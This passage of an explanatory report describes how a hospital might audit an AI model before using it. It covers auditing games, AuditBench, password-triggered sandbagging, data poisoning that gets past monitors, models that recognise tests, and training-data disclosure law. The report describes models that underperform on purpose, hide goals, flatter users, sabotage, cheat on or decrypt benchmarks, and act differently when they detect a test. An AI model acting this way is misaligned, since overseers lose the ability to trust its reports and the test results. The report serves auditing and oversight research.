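Researchers have used auditing games to measure how well people can find hidden faults in models. One team plants a fault in a model, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal connected with reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams found the goal.

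Human teams can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its activations. The agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it became fixed on an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the data search and the tools for interpreting activations were key to finding the goal. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so these rates may overstate how well it would do on other models.

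Inside access was much less decisive in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that deliberately perform worse than they can. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a password. Another team of three or four people had the weights of all five models and 160 person-hours to find the underperformers.

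The searchers classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and were confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy, but Cedar was one of the two underperformers. The first team had trained it to imitate a weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes. That team had also given two of the honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which made them look suspicious. The searchers used probes, small programs that check a model's activations for signs of deception. The probes correctly flagged one of the underperformers but also raised false alarms, and the searchers did not trust them enough to rely on them.

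In a second phase, the searchers had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. When they trained Cedar on a single correct answer, its scores rose so sharply that they realised it had been underperforming. They also cleared one of the honest models, but they dropped their correct suspicion of the other underperformer, Oak, and ended up judging two of the five models correctly. They had run out of time before training Oak on the task where it underperformed. Later analysis suggested that this training would probably have exposed it.

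Training on a correct answer to the same task restored both underperformers to their full ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so it is better for removing underperformance than for detecting it. The game had only five models and one team of searchers, too few to give a reliable detection rate. The results may also understate how easily searchers can find accidental faults, because the faults in this game were planted by people trying to fool them.

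Oak's password shows how inconspicuous a trigger can be. Oak did badly on computer-security exercises when the list of available tools was indented by the usual four spaces, and well when it was indented by two. If the hospital's model were locked in a similar way, a harmless software update that changed the layout of the notes could suddenly make the drafts worse.

Searchers do much better when the model isn't trying to hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. A researcher working with an AI agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models.

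AuditBench is the largest comparison of auditing tools so far. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools and submitted up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

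| Tool the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that collects continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that starts the target's replies for it | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the weights. Each used a second model to write many varied prompts and collect the results. One hidden behaviour was to give researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback. When the target had to write messages as the user, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a clue. The agent found this behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models, but rarely found it with chat alone.

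White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confessing. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Steering towards honesty made results worse on every kind of model, partly because the models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

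Outsiders may still need inside access despite this result. None of the tools in AuditBench let the agent search the training data, which had been one of the keys to winning the earlier game. The agent was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that often used its tools badly, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to get more out of them. The three best tools also need a service that lets customers give the model raw text to continue or write the start of its reply. If the hospital's service accepts only ordinary messages, its examiner can't use any of the three.

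The hospital can estimate what a fruitless search would be worth. Suppose it starts with a 5% suspicion that the model has a hidden behaviour of the AuditBench kind, and its examiner uses ordinary chat, which finds such behaviours 35.5% of the time. If the examiner finds nothing and the method never raises false alarms, the remaining suspicion is

(0.05 × 0.645) ÷ (0.05 × 0.645 + 0.95) ≈ 3.3%

If a search with the best tool found nothing, the hospital's suspicion would fall from 5% to 2.2%. For the models that were hardest to audit, where the tools' success rate averaged 22.2%, it would fall only to 3.9%. The real figures could be worse, because every AuditBench model had something to find, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. If the hospital is worried about a backdoor protected by a digital signature, a search that finds nothing should leave its suspicion at 5%.

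### When the training data looks clean

Examiners with the training data can screen it for harmful material, but data that passes the screening may still do harm. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at Anthropic. They asked a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in ways its developers did not want. The data also had to get past an automated monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses on its real training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts.

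The researchers deliberately made this game one-sided by letting the attacker practise against the developer's monitor, which an outside attacker could not usually do. Anthropic also has other defences. Still, if an examiner reports that the training data passed a safety screen, the hospital should not take this as proof that the model learned nothing harmful from the data.

Screening can also fail because the effect of one batch of data may depend on the rest of the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a harmless behaviour, answering in German. They told a model to reply only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. This produced 5,000 examples, none containing German words. A second copy of the model, trained on these examples alone, never answered in German. The researchers also trained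 a copy on these examples plus 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, but never when it mentioned another name or none.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the first set did not tie the behaviour to the name in particular because every example contained both the name and the number task. The added lists may have done so by showing the same task without the name or the behaviour. They found similar effects in other experiments, including one in which the trained behaviour was harmful. These experiments involved fine-tuning small models, so the effect may differ in the main training of a large one.

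An examiner who suspected the billing contractor's files might sensibly train a small model on those files alone and look for strange behaviour. Finding none would not show that the files were safe, because the behaviour might appear only after the developer mixed them with ordinary medical notes. The examiner would have to repeat the training with a realistic mixture, and even then would need to know which trigger to try.

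### Models that recognise tests

Models often detect when they are being tested, and some behave differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can distort a test in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has inferred that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

A pseudonymous researcher on the forum LessWrong, peralice, gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt also said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence only lowered the rate from 57% to 53%. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes the findings as very tentative, because the work took only a couple of days and this comparison used a single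 task.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might push past a warning it would normally obey.

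A model that recognises a test can also get an inflated score, even if the test and the training data don't overlap. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Inside access helps examiners detect whether a model distinguishes tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained probes on the activations of six models, and in all six the probes could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use better than chance. But a model's activations may differ between the two kinds of prompt without its behaviour changing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, distinguishes recognising a test from changing behaviour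 because of it, and argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead if they don't specify which was measured.

In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to measure how far awareness of being tested shaped the model's behavior. An investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviewed each test conversation, and a judge scored the effect. The score was high in 43% of the conversations, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. An outsider could not have produced this figure. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong author cheema objects that it doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, which is what readers most need to know. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model said so often that it was being tested.

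The hospital can run a small version of peralice's experiment. It could prepare notes that tempt the model to invent a missing fact, such as the patient's weight, and tell the model in half of the cases that this is a test. If the model invented facts in 34% of drafts in one group and 7% in the other, about 31 drafts per group would be enough to detect the difference, according to the formula for comparing patient groups. Detecting a much smaller difference would take thousands. Hsu and Arnesen's results mean that finding no difference would not rule out that the model behaves differently when tested, because it may have inferred from the notes what the hospital was testing.

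The monthly check of 100 random drafts largely avoids this problem, because the model wrote those drafts for real patients. But a check of that size will miss rare failures. To look for those, the hospital has to invent unusual cases, and the more contrived a case is, the more easily the model may recognise it as a test.

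## Auditing tools that the public can use

So far the hospital has designed every test itself. Free software and public datasets could save it much of that work and help people with far fewer resources examine a model.

### What auditors have asked for

Advocates of public auditing tools argue that people notice faults in systems they use every day. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) named this practice and noted that experts usually run audits outside the settings in which people use a system. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group founded by Joy Buolamwini of *Gender Shades*, set out to develop tools for reporting harms and to explore bug bounties, which pay people for reporting faults. The Mozilla Foundation planned a hub for open audit tools and datasets. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes workshops with educators in Hawai'i, where local context affected which outputs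 they found concerning and which tools they needed.

In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of what is missing. They interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build tools for it, at 24 organisations including technology companies, government agencies and newsrooms. They also collected tools from academic papers, news articles and web searches, and sorted them into seven stages of an audit. The latest version of the survey covers 435 tools, a count that *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) repeats. The breakdown below comes from an earlier version, which covered 390.

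| Stage of an audit | What a tool could do for the hospital | Tools found |
|---|---|---|
| Finding harms | Collect reports of bad drafts from family doctors and patients | 43 |
| Setting standards | Turn "serious error" into a checklist for markers | 184 |
| Getting access through the developer | Let the hospital query older versions of the model | 12 |
| Gathering data independently | Record what the service returns each day | 42 |
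| Testing performance | Run the test set and count the errors | 116 |
| Communicating results | Present the findings so that other hospitals can use them | 2 |
| Pressing for remedies | Bring together hospitals with the same complaint | 13 |

Even the large counts include tools that an auditor cannot run. Of the 184 tools for setting standards, 75 were statements of principles and similar documents. For-profit companies built three quarters of the tools that give access through the developer, but only 19% of those for gathering data independently. The interviewees distrusted access that a company could withdraw or restrict, and many wrote their own software instead. They also wanted help with cleaning data, but the survey found no tools for it. One government auditor said that 90% of the work was understanding tables and deciding how to combine them.

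Ojewale and colleagues found no public registry of audit reports either. If another hospital had already tested the same model and found that it omitted allergies, this hospital would probably not know. The researchers searched in English and recruited mainly through their professional networks, so the survey has gaps. The searches for the earlier version also ended in September 2023, before most of the language model tools described below came out.

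### Running tests and automated probes

A test harness is software that sends a set of inputs to a model, scores the answers and records the results. Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024, is a free and widely used example. Anyone who can write a little Python can run it, and it needs only ordinary access to the developer's service. The hospital could load its 2,000 sets of notes and its marking rules once, then repeat the test after every update. Doctors would still have to decide which errors are serious and check the scoring.

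Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses AI to generate tests as it runs, whereas a harness runs tests that someone has already written. The user describes a situation in a paragraph. One model, the auditor, generates the details and holds a conversation with the model under test, and it can go back and try a different approach if the first fails. Another model, the judge, scores the whole transcript on qualities such as deception. Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 leading models with 111 such descriptions and found cases of deception, undermining of oversight and cooperation with misuse.

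The current version comes with more than 170 descriptions and 38 scales for the judge. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a full run usually takes a few hours and requires a "non-trivial API spend". Much of the cost comes from long conversations, because the auditor receives the whole history again at each turn. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, the auditor processes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 30,000 = 465,000 tokens in a 30-turn conversation, and about 79 million in 170 such conversations. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, that is $237. The model under test processes much the same text, so the total would be nearly $500, excluding the judge and the replies.

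The hospital would do better to write a few descriptions of its own. One could include notes with two conflicting doses and a senior doctor who presses the model to leave out the conflict. The hospital should also use capable models as auditor and judge. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* warns that a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing results and that noise from a weak judge can hide real differences. The judge's scores are more reliable for comparing two models than as absolute measures. For example, a deception score of 3 out of 10 does not mean that the model deceives doctors in 30% of drafts.

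Petri works through the public service, but some of its features depend on what the developer permits. By default it does not write the start of the model's replies, because many providers no longer allow this. The most successful tools in AuditBench relied on similar features. Models may also notice that they are being tested. An add-on called Dish is meant to prevent this by using the instructions and surrounding software from a real deployment. Outsiders usually lack the developer's own instructions and software, but the hospital has the instructions it wrote for its wards.

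Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic said the move would help people see the results as neutral. The transfer removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic's researchers wrote much of the original test material, and the documentation's examples use Claude models as auditor and judge, though users can choose other models for both roles.

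The Norwegian research centre Simula developed SimpleAudit with the country's Directorate of Health. It tests models in several languages and includes healthcare scenarios. It can run entirely on local computers with open models, so a hospital that cannot send notes to several AI companies might prefer it. The OECD's *SimpleAudit* page lists no examples of its use, and the OECD does not vet the tools in its catalogue.

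### Looking inside a model and tracing its words

Tools for interpreting a model's activations require access to its weights. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, first released in 2024, consists of hundreds of small networks called sparse autoencoders, which the company trained on the activations of its open-weight Gemma models. Each autoencoder represents a list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a much larger set. A researcher can guess what a feature represents from the texts in which it is strongly active, then turn it up or down to see whether the model's answers change.

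Anyone with a web browser can explore some of these features, but experiments require programming and a suitable graphics card. The guesses can be wrong, and the autoencoders lose some of the information in the activations. The autoencoders are also specific to the models Google trained them on, so the hospital could use them to study how a Gemma model handles the word "allergy", but not to examine the closed model it is considering.

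OLMoTrace searches a model's training data for the same words that appear in its answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool searches the 4.6 trillion tokens behind the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 model in an average of 4.46 seconds per answer. Because reading all the data for each query would take far too long, the tool uses an index, prepared in advance, that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. The program looks up a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, as a person does with a paper dictionary. This takes only about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries. The longest match must then be next to the place where the phrase would belong.

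The program does this from every position in the answer and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. It then scores each remaining phrase by multiplying the relative frequencies of its tokens in the training data, so long phrases and those with unusual words score lowest. It keeps the lowest-scoring phrases, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer. For a 450-token discharge summary, it would keep 23 phrases and retrieve up to ten documents for each. Users see the phrases highlighted and can open the sources. Anyone with a browser can use the tool on the institute's website, but the index needs 40 terabytes of fast storage.

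Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer, and is not evidence that a statement is true. An AI judge gave the top five documents an average relevance score of 1.50 on a scale from 0 to 3. Small changes in wording also defeat the search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables, where it did much worse than another method on passages longer than 15 tokens. If a model repeated one of the hospital's old summaries with every drug and date changed, OLMoTrace might find only short fragments of it.

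The developer of a closed model could offer its customers the same tool without releasing its data, but the customers would have to trust that the developer had indexed everything.

### Audits by people without technical training

IndieLabel is a website for auditing systems that rate comments for toxicity. A user rates a small number of comments, and IndieLabel compares these ratings with other people's to predict how the user would rate thousands more. It then shows where the system and the user are likely to disagree. The method needs the system's scores and a large collection of individual human ratings, but no access to the system's weights.

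*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 17 people without technical training used an auditing tool called IndieLabel to examine Perspective API, a widely used toxicity filter. The participants found problems that experts had already reported, along with others that had received little attention, such as the filter missing veiled hate and wrongly flagging slurs that the groups they target had reclaimed. The paper explains that expert audits can cover only the problems that experts think to test.

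*WeAudit* (2025) describes a similar platform for systems that generate pictures. Over three weeks, 45 users compared images from Stable Diffusion, discussed what they saw and filed 164 reports. Some reports described harms that nobody had previously detected, and ten people in the AI industry reviewed the results. The two studies show that lay users find different problems than experts do, but not that they find more per hour, because neither study gave experts the same task and the same amount of time.

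Having more reviewers helps, as does having different kinds of reviewers. For example, a fault such as advice that makes no sense for a patient who lives alone might affect 1% of drafts, and one reader in five might recognise it. A family doctor who read 20 drafts would then have a 4% chance of reporting it. If 30 family doctors each read 20 different drafts, the chance that at least one would report it would be 70%.

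In February 2026, a project led by the University of Glasgow released a free tool for organising such a review. The organiser describes the system in plain language and invites users and affected people, who choose their own criteria and pass or fail the system. According to the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026), Public Health Scotland and another part of the Scottish health service contributed to the tool's health example, and buyers can use the tool before purchasing a product. The hospital could invite interpreters, patients and family doctors. Their verdicts could reveal what the markers' checklist has left out, but they would not replace the measured error rate, because each person applies a different standard.

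In *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), participants who audited search engines wanted to know more about the data behind the rankings, but felt unable to overcome the provider's greater power. *Queering the Audits* (2026) reports that guided questions helped community members identify concrete harms, though only in hypothetical scenarios. The Eticas Foundation, which conducts audits itself, objects that many proposals for user audits shift the burden from companies to the public. The hospital could answer part of this objection by paying participants. It could also make sure that someone with authority over the contract receives the reports.

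### What fully open models allow, and what they cost

OLMoTrace exists because the Allen Institute publishes the training data for OLMo. Full openness also lets outsiders run experiments. Banaei and colleagues were able to replace a few training documents and repeat a stage of training only because they had the data, its order, the code and an intermediate copy of the model.

Open weights alone do not allow any of this, and the hospital could not search data the developer withheld for the exam questions or its 10,000 summaries. Membership inference is a poor substitute because it rarely identified single documents reliably, even in tests on OLMo.

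Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a fully open language model, in September 2025. They trained versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. A fully open developer can reduce its legal risk as they did, by removing pages from websites that have opted out of AI crawling, including pages collected before the opt-out, and by using a training method that discourages memorisation of long passages.

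Respecting websites' opt-out requests may make a model less useful in medicine. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan and colleagues trained small models with and without data from sites that had opted out. The models' general knowledge hardly suffered, but their performance in specialised fields such as biomedical research fell when the training data excluded major publishers.

Fully open models have also lagged behind closed ones in general ability. In March 2025 the Allen Institute announced that its largest OLMo 2 model was the first fully open model to beat GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model OpenAI had released eight months earlier, on a set of common tests. Part of the gap is due to funding. Later that year the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to the institute's work on open models for science, a small sum compared with the budgets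 of the leading companies.

Publishing training data also gives potential plaintiffs evidence. Meta named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as a data source in its report on the first Llama model, and authors cited that report when they sued Meta in 2023. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make copyrighted text and personal details in the data easier to find. This might help a hospital search for its patients' records, but anyone else could run the same search.

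### Bans, legal threats and other obstacles

Outsiders who test closed models can lose access to them. According to Petri's documentation, providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, and a safety test may need many such requests. Many developers' terms also limit benchmarking, which adds to the risk.

Ojewale and colleagues recount how, in 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers studying its advertising with data that volunteers had donated. Facebook suggested that a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission required this, but backtracked after the commission called the statement inaccurate. Auditors also worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law that could make it a crime to break a website's terms. One journalist preferred an exemption from that law to official access schemes, arguing that platforms had "somehow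 always made it impossible to do real accountability" through such schemes.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks AI companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules for reporting their findings. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts. To prevent abuse, universities or other trusted bodies could vet the researchers, or the company could offer a fair appeal after a ban. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

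Longpre and colleagues followed this in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which deals with what happens after someone finds a flaw. They proposed a standard report, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and a central body to pass each report to every developer it may concern. If the hospital found that its model dropped the third allergy whenever the notes listed three on one line, a useful report would give the model's version, invented notes that reproduce the fault, and how often it occurs. The central body matters because models from different companies often share flaws, and today the hospital would probably tell only its own supplier.

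Support for outside testing of AI models has been partial. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, published a safe-harbour statement for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it, but it does not bind anyone else. Some developers pay for reports on narrow subjects. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a prompt that would defeat its safeguards on biology, but it selected the participants and required confidentiality. In 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks. It found that the researchers' difficulties came largely from companies' control of their own services, which an exemption would not have changed.

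Other testers cannot afford to audit models. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) offers journalists and civil-society groups a method for measuring unfairness with fewer queries. It also warns that companies could use such tools to give false reassurance, for example by auditing only the measures they do well on. A reader can guard against this by asking whether the company chose its measures before it saw the results.

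Developers can also train their models on public tests, or keep adjusting a model until it does well on them. Petri's scenario descriptions are public, and Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A comparison that relies on those descriptions may favor Claude, even if nobody intended it. The hospital can write new scenarios and keep them private. If a model does much better on the public scenarios than on private ones of similar difficulty, the hospital should give little weight to its public scores.

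### The hospital chooses between two models

Suppose the hospital tests a fully open model on the same 2,000 sets of notes as its closed candidate. The closed model makes six serious errors (0.3%) and the open model makes 12 (0.6%). Both pass, since the hospital's rule allows up to 12. If the rates hold, the open model would produce 60 more dangerous drafts a year. If the doctors who sign the drafts catch nine in ten, six more would reach family doctors. The 95% interval for the difference in error rates runs from about −0.1 to +0.7 percentage points, so the open model may be no worse than the closed one, or the gap may be more than twice the 0.3 points observed.

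Running the open model would cost more than using the closed service. A model with 32 billion weights needs about 64 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, which fits on one large graphics card. Renting two such cards, one as a spare, would cost about $35,000 a year at an assumed $2 an hour each. The hospital would also need staff to maintain them. If each draft used 5,000 tokens of notes and 600 of output, the closed service would charge about $480 a year, at $3 per million tokens of notes and $15 per million tokens of output.

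In return, the hospital would hold its own copy of the model, which the developer could not change. The hospital could search the training data for the exam questions and the contractor's summaries. It could also examine the weights for hidden behaviour, though a well-made backdoor might escape detection. None of these checks would reveal whether the closed model's developer had bought the summaries.

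The hospital can estimate the value of controlling updates. If an unannounced update raised the closed model's error rate from 0.3% to 2%, the model would produce about 28 additional dangerous drafts each month, and three of them would get past the doctors. After two months, the update would have cancelled out the closed model's advantage for the year. But the doctors should notice the jump well before then from their weekly count of corrected errors.

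The closed model is therefore the safer choice for patients if the hospital keeps up its monitoring and the developer agrees to give notice of changes. If the developer refuses, or if the hospital must be certain that its model was not trained on its patients' records, the open model may be worth its extra errors and expense. The hospital could also keep the open model installed as a backup in case the developer withdraws the version the doctors tested.

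## Laws and courts that compel disclosure

The developer may refuse to tell the hospital what it trained the model on. California and the European Union now require developers to publish some information about their training data, and plaintiffs in a few lawsuits have been able to search the data itself. The published description is rarely more than a few pages of generalities, but a search could answer the hospital's fourth question.

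### Levels of data disclosure

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts disclosures into five levels. The two lowest consist of documentation, and the other three give some kind of access to the data.

| Level | What the developer provides | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Sources, size, cleaning, and whether the data includes personal or copyrighted material | Very little from the model's answers, though a large omission may show |
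| 1b. Supply chain information | Vendors, licences, consent, and the pay of data workers | Nothing from the model's answers; a vendor or worker may complain if an entry is false |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no for any document the outsider submits | Some of the yeses, by extraction, but none of the noes |
| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data, or instructions for producing it | Whether the model was trained on that part, but not what the developer left out |
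| 2c. Full access | All the data | Anything a search can find, if the data is complete |

The hospital needs different levels of access to answer its different questions. Suppose the training data consists of 10 billion documents, including all 10,000 summaries that the billing contractor held. A random sample of 1,000 documents would show what share of the data is in Spanish to within about three percentage points, which would help with the question about patient groups. But only one document in a million would be one of the summaries, so the hospital would need to sample 3 million documents for a 95% chance of finding even one. Membership access would work better for finding the summaries, if the hospital could trust the answers.

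Shen and colleagues describe three gaps between what disclosure laws promise and what they achieve. One is the specification gap, which exists when a law requires less disclosure than its aim calls for. A patient who wants to know whether a developer used their record needs membership access, and no current law provides it. Rules on data quality have a similar weakness, because, as Cen and Alur point out, a model's fairness also depends on its design and settings.

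The enforcement gap arises when nobody makes companies disclose or checks what they write. Advocates of AI transparency often cite US nutrition labels as a model, but regulators have enforced the labeling rules poorly. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products had labels with the wrong vitamin A and C content. It later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

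Even accurate disclosures may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Buyers may not understand them or may have no better product to switch to, and companies may comply in unhelpful ways. For example, after US law required food makers to declare sesame, more products listed it, because companies risked less by declaring too much than too little.

### California's training-data law

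Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since January 2022, including free ones. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics. These include the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when the data was collected, and when the developer first used it. The summary must also cover the number of data points, their types, and whether the datasets include personal information, aggregate consumer information, or material under copyright, trademark or patent. The other topics are how the datasets serve the system's purpose, how and why the developer cleaned or changed them, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning data generated by a model.

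Train-test overlap is not among the twelve. An early draft of the bill required "a description" of the data, but lawmakers reduced this to a summary after industry groups objected that the bill threatened trade secrets. Lawmakers also let developers give sizes as ranges.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers its systems as a group. It lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives the size as trillions of tokens. Google posted a similarly brief statement for all its generative products, from Search to YouTube. It says the datasets "may include" copyrighted material and that some include "aggregate consumer information and/or personal information". Anthropic gave the most detail, including some on how it acquired and processed data. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three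 is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many other developers to model their disclosures on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, so those may also be vague.

Google's statement would be true whether Google had bought millions of patient records or none, so the hospital could not disprove it with any evidence about patient records.

Some medical products may also fall outside the law. AB 2013 applies to systems made for "members of the public", which the law defines to exclude a hospital's medical staff. A company that built a drafting tool only for hospital doctors could argue that it doesn't have to publish anything.

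AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and sets no penalties. The likely route is California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation, and a court would have to decide how many violations a missing summary amounts to. Private parties can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money or property, and they can win an order or their money back but no penalty. Shen and colleagues warn that a developer afraid of copyright suits might rationally prefer to break this law. The state's Justice Department has at least asked for money to monitor compliance, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

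### xAI v. Bonta

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a short summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would require more, and asked for a preliminary injunction to stop California from enforcing the law against it during the case.

xAI's first claim relied on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. Trade secrets can be property, and xAI argued that publishing details of its datasets would destroy their value by giving competitors a roadmap. Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes him criticising xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading". PPC Land (2026) reports that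 xAI had conceded that many developers' datasets overlap, and had not alleged that its own were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive.

xAI also claimed that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The answer depends largely on which test a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. The intermediate test, named after the *Central Hudson* case, requires a law that directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. A third test, from *Zauderer*, is more lenient (PPC Land wrongly calls it stricter) and covers factual, uncontroversial disclosures that are not unduly burdensome. Bernal held that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people choose a product, and applied the intermediate test. He saw nothing political in a consumer wanting to know whether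 a developer had used certain medical data, so as to judge whether the model was reliable enough for their purposes.

News reports gave different impressions of this ruling. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Bernal as finding "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, while Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals". Both quotations are accurate, but the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that the "distinct possibility" applied only to the speech claim and fell short of the likelihood of success that an injunction requires. Bernal also rejected, for now, xAI's third claim, that the law is too vague to follow, noting that xAI called the word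 "dataset" unclear but used it with ease throughout its own complaint.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified a single secret it would have to publish. Outside groups filed briefs too. In one, AI researchers argued that undisclosed training data can conceal benchmark contamination, another name for train-test overlap, as MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports. They are right about the danger, but AB 2013 does not require developers to measure it.

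The court heard the case on 18 November 2026, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The proceedings before Bernal are on hold, and developers must still comply with the law. A broad ruling for xAI on free-speech grounds could endanger other disclosure laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A ruling for xAI on trade-secret or vagueness grounds would probably threaten fewer of them.

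California's position has a weakness that the first disclosures have made worse. If summaries are general enough to protect secrets, xAI can argue that they don't help consumers, and Bernal wrote that a fuller record might demonstrate their "limited utility". Requiring enough detail to make the summaries useful would strengthen xAI's trade-secret claim.

### What the EU's regulator sees

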